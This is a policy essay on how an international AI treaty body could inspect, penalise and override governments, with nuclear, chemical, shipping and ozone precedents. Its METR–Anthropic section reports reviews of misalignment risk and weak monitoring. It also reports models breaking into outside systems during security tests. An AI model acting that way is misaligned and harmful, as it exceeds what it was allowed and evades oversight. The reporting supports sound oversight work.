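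Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November he rejected unlimited inspections while military threats continued and said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption was blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report from the Iranian state media outlet PressTV. His argument doesn't explain the undeclared particles, which inspectors found years before the attacks, but damaged sites are a real obstacle to inspection.

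Inspectors detected the problem, and the Board acted against the wishes of two permanent members of the Security Council. But nobody could make Iran give inspectors access afterwards, and the attacks left them unable to monitor the uranium. A government deciding whether to declare its data centres would notice that inspectors' records can also serve as a list of targets. This would be a particular worry under the 2025 draft, which allows military strikes as a last resort.

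The IAEA is also an imperfect model because the NPT exempts the most powerful states from mandatory inspections. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers accept them voluntarily, at civilian sites they choose. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have to start with the United States and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work. Hatz replies that such differences can be useful because they help identify in advance which nuclear methods would fail for AI.

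### How spies compromised the Iraq commission

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. It had few staff of its own, so governments lent it inspectors. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane, and several intelligence services told it where to look.

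Iraq moved documents and equipment before inspectors arrived, so from 1996 the commission listened to the radio traffic of the security services hiding them. This brought the commission closer to American, British and Israeli intelligence. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the operation for its own spying. According to The Washington Post, American agents had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's camera network without telling the commission, and used it to listen to the Iraqi military.

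By then the inspectors had left Iraq. They withdrew on 16 December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. The targets included the forces that guarded Saddam Hussein. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and now it had evidence. It never let the commission back, and the country had no UN weapons inspectors for almost four years.

The Security Council set up a successor, UNMOVIC, with different rules. Its inspectors were UN employees paid out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted that UNMOVIC give them no information in return. That is a sensible rule for an AI panel, which will also need tips about hidden data centres. By contrast, the technical body in the 2025 draft passes everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. Those two might accept this because each learns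 about the other, but a third country with a promising AI company would have good reason to refuse.

### Secrets and insiders

Companies and armies have legitimate secrets, but inspectors can often do their work without learning them. When OPCW inspectors analyse a sample at a chemical plant, they can set their instrument to report only the chemicals listed under the Chemical Weapons Convention and hide everything else, including the company's recipes.

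An inspector visiting an AI developer could bring a sealed test that runs on the developer's computers and returns only a pass or a fail. The developer could check beforehand that the test sends nothing else out. For a military data centre, a treaty might restrict inspectors to counting chips and measuring electricity use. This would reveal a large training run but not its purpose, so the limits on training would have to apply to armies too.

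Insiders can tell inspectors about things that instruments would not find. Iraq did not admit that it had filled bombs and missiles with biological agents until Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. He returned six months later after being promised a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

Most AI employees who report a violation would risk being sued and losing their careers, but not their lives. The treaty could oblige every party to protect people who report to the panel from dismissal and prosecution, and to make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against such reports. It could also provide for rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. Rewards also attract false reports,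 so the panel would need staff to sort them. In a country that treats such reports as treason, a legal promise would give little protection without an offer of asylum abroad.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, recently tried something close to inspection. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks of its models, and METR reviewed parts of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages but did neither.

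The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders working from a document could judge whether the company's conclusion followed from its evidence, but they could not look for evidence it had missed.

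In October Anthropic began giving METR much deeper access. Six METR employees received desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic pays METR nothing and cannot veto its reports, but can make it remove certain kinds of information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of this information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive.

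METR used its deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot easily judge who is right, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw all of that evidence were unsure what it meant, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

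Inspectors will remain uncertain about AI risks even with more access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. A treaty body could count chips from its first day, but it would have to develop many of its safety tests while using them.

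In one case, the prospect of outside scrutiny did help uncover an incident. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from seven months earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

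All this access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. By mid-October OpenAI had announced no similar plan, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). A treaty could require every large developer to give the panel access. It could also let the panel show redacted evidence to a few cleared specialists from several governments, who could check the panel's reasoning without publishing a rival's secrets.

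### Penalties

An expert body can most easily impose a penalty by withholding something it controls. Two bodies under the Kyoto Protocol did this without needing approval from an assembly of governments. The board that issued carbon credits relied on private firms to check projects, and it suspended two of the largest, DNV in 2008 and SGS in 2009, after finding serious flaws in their work. The enforcement branch had ten members who served in a personal capacity. In 2008 the branch barred Greece from carbon trading for almost seven months because Greece's system for counting its emissions was inadequate.

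An AI panel could refuse permits, suspend a testing laboratory, or take away a company's right to import chips. It could also set fines from a fixed scale in the treaty, and national courts would have to collect them.

A more drastic method is to build the penalty into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence code. If the codes expired every 90 days and the panel issued new ones, it could stop a violator by withholding them. They acknowledge that such hardware is not ready, and existing chips would keep working without it. Governments would also hesitate to give a foreign body, or anyone who hacked it, the power to shut down their data centres.

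The panel should refer any decision to punish a whole country to governments. The conference of the parties can suspend a country's voting rights, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's in April 2021 for using chemical weapons. Decisions on sanctions and military force belong to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

Governments can stop a veto from blocking a penalty by agreeing on the penalty in advance, as Baruch wanted in 1946. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it arranged for them to return thirty days after a participant complained, unless it passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so make the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refuse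 to recognise them, which greatly reduces their effect.

### Outsiders and leavers

Like the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with states that have not joined. Its parties may not sell the more dangerous listed chemicals to non-parties, and all but four countries have joined. Such a rule would suit advanced chips because so few companies make them. However, most come from Taiwan, which is not a UN member and might be unable to sign. The IAEA faced the same problem and inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan under an arrangement that involves the United States.

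States can also leave a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded to inspect two sites that it suspected held evidence of undeclared plutonium. The treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it declared that only that last day of notice remained. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

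Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was about to miss its emissions target by a wide margin. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended, so it escaped any penalty.

A treaty can make leaving slower and less rewarding. It could require twelve months' notice and allow inspections and penalties for earlier violations to continue after a state has left. It could also require the state to return chips and equipment it received as a party. The 2025 draft goes further by requiring a state to give up its large chip clusters before it leaves. A government determined to build a dangerous AI would probably ignore this rule, but it would have to do so openly, which would give others some months of warning.

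### Who pays

One large funder can do great damage by leaving. The United States was the WHO's biggest donor, giving about $1.28 billion in 2022–23. President Trump ordered a withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and cut nearly a quarter of its staff. Other rich countries were also reducing aid, so the American departure explains only part of these cuts. The United States also left without paying about $260 million in dues, which the WHO has no way to collect.

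A funder can get much of the same influence by threatening to leave. The United States pays more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and governments knew this when they voted on its demand to dismiss José Bustani in 2002. It also pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget of just over €400 million a year.

An AI panel would be more vulnerable to governments withholding their dues. If it shared its costs as the UN does, the United States would pay 22% and China about 20%, so the two governments it most needed to inspect would supply about 42% of its money. With a budget of $300 million, the panel would lose at least $60 million if either withheld its dues for a year.

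The parties could cap any state's share at, say, 10% and keep a reserve worth a year's spending. The cap would require poorer countries to pay more unless industry contributed. Since 1978, companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea have paid into an international fund that compensates victims of tanker spills. If companies spent $300 billion a year on AI chips, a 0.1% fee would cover the whole budget. The panel would lose income whenever it restricted chip sales, but the reserve would cover some of the loss. The fee would make the panel less dependent on Washington and Beijing, but it would still need governments to make the companies pay.

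### Acting without the great powers

| Power | Precedent | Can the body use it against a great power's wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a finding | IAEA Board on Iran, 2026 | Yes, by majority vote |
| Suspend treaty rights | Syria's vote in the OPCW, 2021 | Yes, if no state has a veto |
| Inspect a smaller state | IAEA, OPCW | Yes, if that state lets inspectors in |
| Inspect a great power | OPCW inspectors at American chemical weapons depots | No |
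| Restrict trade | Chemical Weapons Convention, Montreal Protocol | Partly, if the main suppliers take part |
| Stop a training run | None | Only in a country that enforces the order |
| Impose UN sanctions | Iran, 2006 | No, unless the Security Council agreed to them earlier |

Russia opposed the suspension of its ally Syria from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and lost the vote by 87 to 15. In 2023 it also failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council. A great power can therefore lose a vote in a technical organisation, but inspectors cannot enter its data centres unless it lets them in. The United States let OPCW inspectors watch it destroy its chemical weapons, which it finished doing in 2023, because it had decided it no longer wanted them.

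Smaller countries get most of their leverage from trade. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a group of states including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could seriously slow an AI project in most of the world. The group could do much less against the United States, whose companies make essential parts of those machines and whose defence treaties protect all three countries. China already cannot buy the most advanced machines and is trying to build its own.

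## Rules that let states keep the last word

A government that agrees to obey a panel of experts will want a way to cancel decisions it cannot accept. Treaties already contain many rules for this, which differ most in what happens when governments do nothing. Under some, a technical change takes effect only if enough states approve it, and under others it takes effect unless enough states object. This default can matter more than the number of votes required, because many governments are absent or undecided on most technical questions.

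### Eight rules compared

| Rule | If states do nothing | What settles the matter | Can one state stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment, the usual rule for treaty text | No change | Each state ratifies for itself, often with a minimum number before the change starts | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | No change | Two thirds of the votes cast, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | No |
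| Drug scheduling under the 1961 convention | No change | A majority of the votes cast in a commission of 53 states | No |
| Chemical weapons annex | A change that the Executive Council recommends takes effect | One objection sends it to the conference of the parties, where two thirds can adopt it | No |
| Shipping rules under tacit acceptance | An adopted change takes effect after at least 16 months | A third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, can stop it | Yes |
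| Aviation standards | An adopted standard takes effect, in three months at the earliest in most cases | A majority of all member states can disapprove it | Yes, by reporting a difference |
| International Health Regulations | An adopted change takes effect after a year | No joint objection once the World Health Assembly has adopted it | Yes, by rejecting it within ten months |
| Seabed mining plans | A plan that the expert commission recommends goes ahead, normally after 60 days | Two thirds of the Council's votes, with majorities in each of four groups, can refuse it | No |

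### When silence means no

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty says otherwise. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, found that 335 of 691 environmental agreements had their own amendment rules. Most of these rules still let any party veto the adoption of an amendment. Parties had amended the agreements with their own rules 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. The rules may explain only part of this difference, because they are more common in large treaties, which are hard to renegotiate from scratch.

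The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) goes further by letting a majority speed up a phase-out for every party. Under Article 2, the parties must first seek consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, and the decision becomes binding six months after they receive notice of it. At first, the majority had to include countries responsible for at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals, so a few large users could block a change. In 1990 the parties replaced that test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

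The parties made such adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. In 2007, for instance, they brought forward the end of one group of refrigerants by ten years. They have relied on consensus rather than outvoting each other, but the voting rule still matters because, as Bélanger and Morin point out, negotiators consider how a vote would turn out when they seek consensus. A government that expects to be outvoted will usually settle for a concession.

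Drug scheduling gives experts a formal role but leaves the decision to governments. In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis from the 1961 drug convention's strictest list, which is for especially dangerous drugs with little medical use. The 53 governments on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs put off the vote until 2 December 2020, when they approved the change 27 to 25, with one abstention. Cannabis stayed on another list that still requires strict controls. The commission accepted none of the WHO's other five proposals on cannabis.

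If one government had changed sides, the vote would have been tied and cannabis would have kept its existing classification. The WHO's doctors could judge whether cannabis has medical uses, but many governments were voting on what the change would signal about recreational use. A 1971 treaty on drugs such as LSD requires votes from two thirds of all the commission's members, or 36, to make such a change. Under that rule, the proposal would have fallen nine votes short.

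This procedure suits a question about values but is a poor model for a list of dangerous DNA sequences. If each update had to wait almost two years for a vote, the list would be out of date before governments approved it.

### When silence means yes

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for 193 states. A commission of aviation specialists reviews each standard before the organization's Council of governments adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of the member states (97) register their disapproval, which has never happened. A state that cannot comply must report how its practice differs from the standard, so that airlines and other governments know what to expect there.

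The Council can also move quickly on technical matters. On 22 February 2016, it banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because it was worried about fires, and the ban took effect 39 days later. The Council did this by changing detailed instructions that an annex on dangerous goods already made binding. A drafter would want something close to this for a list of restricted AI methods. However, airlines had a strong reason to cooperate because a fire would destroy their own aircraft.

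Any government can opt out of changes to international health rules on its own. In 2022, the World Health Assembly adopted a shorter timetable for future changes to the International Health Regulations, but Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected it. When the assembly created the "pandemic emergency" category in 2024, most states therefore had until July 2025 to opt out, while these four had until March 2026. The United States rejected the 2024 changes a day before its deadline.

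Opt-outs keep reluctant governments inside a treaty, but each government can end up with a different set of duties. Under the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, Australia had accepted none of the 20 additions to the original list when Bélanger and Morin checked, India had accepted eight, and China eleven. If one country opted out of a FLOP limit, every company that wanted to exceed the limit could move its training there.

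The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot opt out of a change to its annex, but a single party can delay one. In October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury attack, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the Novichok agents. The Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019, and it would have been approved if no party had objected within 90 days. Russia objected, so the decision went to the conference of the parties, which adopted the change by consensus that November, together with a revised Russian proposal. Both took effect on 7 June 2020, after a fixed 180-day wait.

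Russia's objection therefore caused a delay of more than seven months, but it did not give Russia a veto. That is a reasonable compromise for a chemical that few laboratories can make. Even without an objection, the procedure can take about a year, because the Council has 90 days to make its recommendation and the fixed waiting period is added to that.

The rule that most favours experts applies to seabed mining. The International Seabed Authority controls deep-sea mining beyond national jurisdiction, and its Legal and Technical Commission reviews each company's plan. If the commission recommends a plan, the 36 governments on the Council can refuse it only with two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in each of four groups of states. Three of these groups have four members each, so two governments in one of them could save a plan that the other 34 wanted to refuse.

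The Council has issued about thirty contracts for exploration and has never refused a plan that the commission recommended. This may be a precedent for an AI panel that issues permits, though the Council's default of approval favors the company seeking the contract. Industrial countries insisted on that default in 1994 because they feared that a majority of developing countries would block their companies. Whether such a default makes the world safer depends on what the experts propose, because it would protect a permit for a dangerous experiment as well as a stop order from political delay.

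### The shipping vote of October 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has used tacit acceptance for about fifty years. Under Article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), two thirds of the parties voting can adopt a change to an annex. Governments then have at least ten months to object, and the change takes effect six months after that period ends. It is blocked if a third of the parties object, or a smaller group whose merchant fleets make up half the world's tonnage. A single government can also exempt itself.

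Governments usually don't object to amendments. The treaty record *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* shows that no government objected to a change to the rules on ships' garbage, so it took effect on 1 August 2005, the date the IMO's environment committee had chosen. Bélanger and Morin report that governments have amended the IMO's main safety convention 58 times.

The Net-Zero Framework was a much harder case. Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2023 the IMO's members agreed to bring them to net zero by around 2050. The framework would have set a stricter and a looser limit on large ships' emissions per unit of energy. Owners would have paid $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would have gone into a fund for clean fuels and poorer countries.

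The environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States did not attend the meeting. Approval only sent the text to governments for study, and the committee planned to adopt it in October. Under tacit acceptance it would have taken effect in 2027, in time for the first year of measurements in 2028.

Over the summer the United States campaigned against what it called a global carbon tax. It threatened supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and tariffs, as Wittels (2025) reported in *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*. On 15 October, the second day of the meeting, it also proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the framework, which the convention allows the committee to do when it adopts a change. Silence would then count as refusal, and the framework would take effect only after two thirds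 of the parties, with half the world's tonnage, had formally accepted it.

Explicit acceptance might have kept the framework from entering into force even if the committee had adopted it. The IMO itself has indicated that the procedure rarely succeeds, according to the Ammonia Energy Association's *IMO*. The text also set fixed dates, so if ratification had been slow, some duties might have started before the rules creating them were in force, as the shipowners' association BIMCO pointed out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025).

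According to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, the drafters put both procedures into the text and left the choice to the full committee. The committee never chose between them. A vote was near when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and on 17 October governments agreed to do so by 57 votes to 49.

Supporters also hesitated because they doubted that they could win by a large enough margin. Governments with half the world's tonnage could still have objected in writing afterwards, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* noted. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40% of the world's tonnage, because shipowners worldwide register there. A drafter should be wary of copying this test, because if an AI treaty weighted objections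 by computing power, the United States could probably block any change alone.

### The framework since the adjournment

The adjournment also delayed some unrelated technical changes, including the creation of an area in the North-East Atlantic where ships must use cleaner fuel. IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session* records that the committee adopted these changes separately in spring 2026. The ordinary procedure therefore still worked for changes that no powerful government wanted to stop.

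The framework was still stalled in March 2026, when the United States asked the IMO to stop considering it and not to resume the adjourned session. The United States also backed a proposal from Algeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia and five others that criticized the framework, according to ENGINE's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Nearly a hundred delegations spoke about the framework that spring, and the committee planned to resume the session on 4 December. The text was largely unchanged after another round of talks in September (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026).

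In the last week of November, an IMO working group failed to agree on a text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reported a University College London summary saying that most of the governments that spoke still supported the original design. Several delegations now argued that compulsory payments did not belong in the annex on air pollution (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026)). The IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that the parties could put them there.

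On 30 November the committee extended its regular meeting into 4 December, the day it had reserved for the vote. The meeting ended with a three-page outline but no legal text. American officials had reportedly threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of states that supported the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

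The outline weakens the framework by replacing the two limits with one, which would split in two at an unspecified later date. Owners who missed their target could invest in clean shipping projects and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would probably be the last to benefit from such investments (*Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026)).

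The new rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. According to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*, the committee will discuss them on 8 April 2027 and again that October, and it could resume its adjourned session on 15 October, two years after the session began. The April talks will concern the new text, not the old framework.

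*Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, defended the decision not to vote. He argued that a forced result could have made it harder to agree on the guidelines and checks that the rules need. This is a serious argument, because a shipping rule depends on the governments that inspect ships in port. Tom Pickerell of the World Resources Institute saw a greater danger in governments trading away what they had agreed in 2025 for the sake of consensus (*Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). So far, governments have lost two years and a good part of the framework without reaching consensus.

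### What went wrong

The framework never reached the stage of tacit acceptance, in which states that do not formally object are counted as consenting. Its opponents targeted the earlier steps, where supporters needed a two-thirds majority to adopt the text but opponents needed only a simple majority to postpone it. They also tried to replace the tacit acceptance rule during the meeting, which the convention allowed.

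The result might have been different if governments had needed votes to cancel the fuel limits rather than to adopt them. Suppose that all 57 governments that voted to adjourn opposed the framework (some probably just wanted more time) and that the other 49 supported it. Adoption required two thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106, so the framework would have failed. But if a panel of experts had already set the limits, the 57 opponents would have been too few to cancel them. They would have needed 89 votes if cancelling took a majority of all 176 IMO members, as the aviation rule would require, or 71 if it took two thirds of the votes cast.

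Governments would probably never have given experts that much power over shipping. BIMCO observed that the framework was a large adjustment, since it required expensive fuels that were barely on the market and created a fund to collect very large sums. A price on emissions and a fund to spend the money seem to belong in a treaty's main text. But governments may fight over more than taxes, since a lower FLOP limit could cost a few companies more than the framework would have cost most shipowners.

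### How often would a decision survive?

Suppose each government independently objects to a given expert decision with probability p, and one objection cancels it. If n governments hold a veto, the decision survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1, it survives 81% of the time with two veto holders, as in the 2025 draft agreement between the United States and China. With ten, it survives 35% of the time, and with 193, about once in 700 million decisions.

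If cancelling a decision takes two thirds of the 193 parties, opponents need 129 votes. On average only about 19 governments would object, and the chance of reaching 129 is negligible. Even a rule that let one third of the parties cancel a decision would be safe, since 65 objections are almost as unlikely.

These last results are too optimistic because they assume that governments decide independently. In practice, governments have allies, trade with the same powerful countries and read the same evidence. Suppose instead that one decision in ten is contested, and that each government objects to a contested decision with probability 0.7 and to any other decision with probability 1/30. The average probability of an objection is still 0.1, because 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 0.1. At the extreme, all governments might object to the same one decision in ten and to no others.

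| Votes needed to cancel | Survives if governments object independently | Survives if one decision in ten is contested | Survives if all governments object together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| 1 of 10 | 35% | 64% | 90% |
| 1 of 193 | Almost never | 0.1% | 90% |
| 65 of 193 | Almost always | 90% | 90% |
| 129 of 193 | Almost always | 91.5% | 90% |

The more governments agree on which decisions to oppose, the less the override rule matters. If they all object to the same decisions, a single veto cancels no more decisions than a two-thirds vote would. In the middle case, the two-thirds rule cancels about 85% of the contested decisions and none of the others. That is how an override should work if governments have good reasons to object, but if they are giving in to threats, the experts lose the decisions that matter most.

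The threshold makes the most difference when opinion is divided. If a campaign persuaded 60% of governments instead of 70%, opponents would reach 129 votes only about 3% of the time, but they would always reach 65. The wording also matters, because "two thirds of the parties" means 129 votes, while "two thirds of the votes cast" would have meant 71 in the vote that adjourned the shipping talks. A powerful government can win over 71 governments much more easily than 129, especially if it can persuade others not to attend.

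For two veto holders, the average of 81% overstates how often orders against their own companies would survive. China would rarely object to an order against an American company, but the United States often would. If each government vetoed 80% of the orders against its own companies and 5% of those against its rival's, an order against a company from either country would survive with probability 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%. The experts' decisions would stand on routine matters, but most of their orders would be vetoed in the disputes they were set up to settle.

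### Matching the rule to the decision

Changes to the treaty text should need ratification, because a government that has not agreed to them will probably not enforce them. Drafters can still avoid the worst delays by letting an amendment take effect among the states that have ratified it, as long as those states include the countries that matter for the technology.

The Montreal rule is probably the best model for the annex. The parties to an AI treaty could set the range for the FLOP limit by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the countries with large data centres and a majority of the others. The result would bind every party. The group with large data centres must not be too small. If it consisted of only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. In a group of ten, six would have to agree.

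The Montreal timetable is too slow, however. Governments must receive a proposal six months before the meeting, and any change they adopt takes effect six months after they are notified. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a new FLOP limit would be six times too loose by the time it applied. The parties could shorten both periods to a month, or vote for a limit that decreases on a set schedule.

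Operational decisions should take effect immediately and stand unless a majority of all the parties votes to cancel them within, say, 60 days. Wilson's stricter option would require two thirds of the parties to cancel a decision, so one could stand even if 120 of 193 governments objected, which would be hard to defend. A simple majority would be 97, still far more than the 57 votes that stopped the shipping talks. Absent governments would count as not objecting, so opponents could not win by keeping others away.

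This default should apply only when the experts are restricting something or carrying out a routine task. Raising a safety limit or permitting a new kind of dangerous experiment should require governments' approval first. Otherwise a busy conference could let through a risk that nobody had voted for, as the seabed rule allows.

Opt-outs have a smaller role. They may persuade a hesitant government to join, and they do little harm when they apply to rules about the format of reports or the training of inspectors, but they do great harm when they apply to limits on AI training or lists of dangerous DNA.

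Emergency orders, which lapse unless governments confirm them, are the most vulnerable to the tactic Saudi Arabia used in 2025. If an order lapses after thirty days, its opponents can end it by getting the meeting adjourned for a month. The treaty should require a vote before the deadline and keep the order in force until that vote. It should also let governments vote in writing and confirm orders by a simple majority of the votes cast.

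The treaty should also set these procedures in advance. If governments can switch from tacit to explicit acceptance when making a decision, as the shipping convention allows, they will argue about which procedure to use whenever they disagree about the decision itself.

None of this will matter if the United States and China refuse to join. Bélanger and Morin found that treaties between very unequal partners are less likely to contain amendment rules, and that any they do contain protect each state's control more closely. Powerful governments apparently prefer to renegotiate, because they usually do well at it. They are therefore unlikely to accept a rule under which 97 other governments decide whether an American or Chinese order stands.

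A drafter could offer the two governments a joint veto instead of separate ones, so that the experts' decision would stand unless both objected. If each objected independently with probability 0.1, the decision would stand 99% of the time. The gain is largest for orders against one side's company. With the figures above, the joint veto would cancel 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, of these orders, so 96% would stand, compared with 19% under separate vetoes. The governments could still act together to stop a panel whose judgment had become unsound, but neither could protect its own companies alone.

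Washington and Beijing might trade favours, with Washington agreeing to cancel an order against a Chinese company in return for the same help later. Other countries would have reason to resent that, so the treaty could let a majority of the parties reverse a joint veto. Washington might also dislike needing Beijing's consent to free an American company from an order. But Beijing would need Washington's consent too, and each would be assured that the other could not exempt itself alone.

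## Fitting the delegation into national constitutions

An order can have no legal effect on the company it concerns even if the treaty's parties never vote to overturn it. A treaty creates duties between governments, and each country's constitution determines whether those duties also count as law in its courts. In Britain a treaty doesn't change anyone's legal rights until Parliament passes an act, while in the Netherlands some treaty rules apply directly. American courts apply some treaties directly but enforce others only after Congress passes a law to implement them.

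In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners about their right to contact their consulate and had to review their cases. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. The US Supreme Court agreed in 2008 that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that Texas did not have to follow it because Congress had passed no law to carry it out. Texas executed Medellín that August. An AI company that received a stop order from a treaty body could make the same argument as Texas.

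### The methyl bromide case

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests, damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted its schedule to require developed countries to stop making and using the gas by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree on later. The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. In March 2004, after an earlier meeting had ended in deadlock, the parties allowed it 8,942 tonnes, of which at most 7,659 could be newly produced or imported. They had also decided that a country should allow new production only if its existing stocks were insufficient.

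The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks were apparently at least as large as the whole allowance. It also let other users draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties' later decisions limited what the EPA could lawfully do. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA grant exemptions only if they are consistent with the protocol, and the protocol leaves the details to those decisions.

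The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), it held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law'" under the Clean Air Act. If they were, the judges reasoned, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Because American judges try to read statutes in a way that avoids such constitutional problems, the court treated the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating with each other.

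The judges accepted that a later decision might help a court interpret an unclear word in a treaty. But the protocol contained no details about the exemptions to interpret, only an "agreement to agree". Judge Raymond Randolph imagined a treaty to save fuel whose parties later agree on a top speed of 45 miles per hour. Nobody would think that American speed limits had changed. The other parties to the protocol also seemed to see their decisions as political, since they approved the next year's American exemptions without complaining about the EPA's rule.

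NRDC at least established its right to sue. The judges first dismissed the case because the risk to any one member seemed trivial. They changed their minds after experts put the added lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer at between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000, or two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. People who fear an AI catastrophe would find it harder to sue, because nobody can calculate that risk so precisely.

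The judges did not decide whether Congress can adopt future treaty changes in advance. The Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", which seems to cover later changes to the phase-out schedule. Both sides agreed that the decisions on critical uses were not adjustments, so the definition's validity was not at issue. Judge Harry Edwards added that the ruling did not settle whether an international tribunal's judgments bind American courts. The Supreme Court largely answered that question in Medellín v. Texas.

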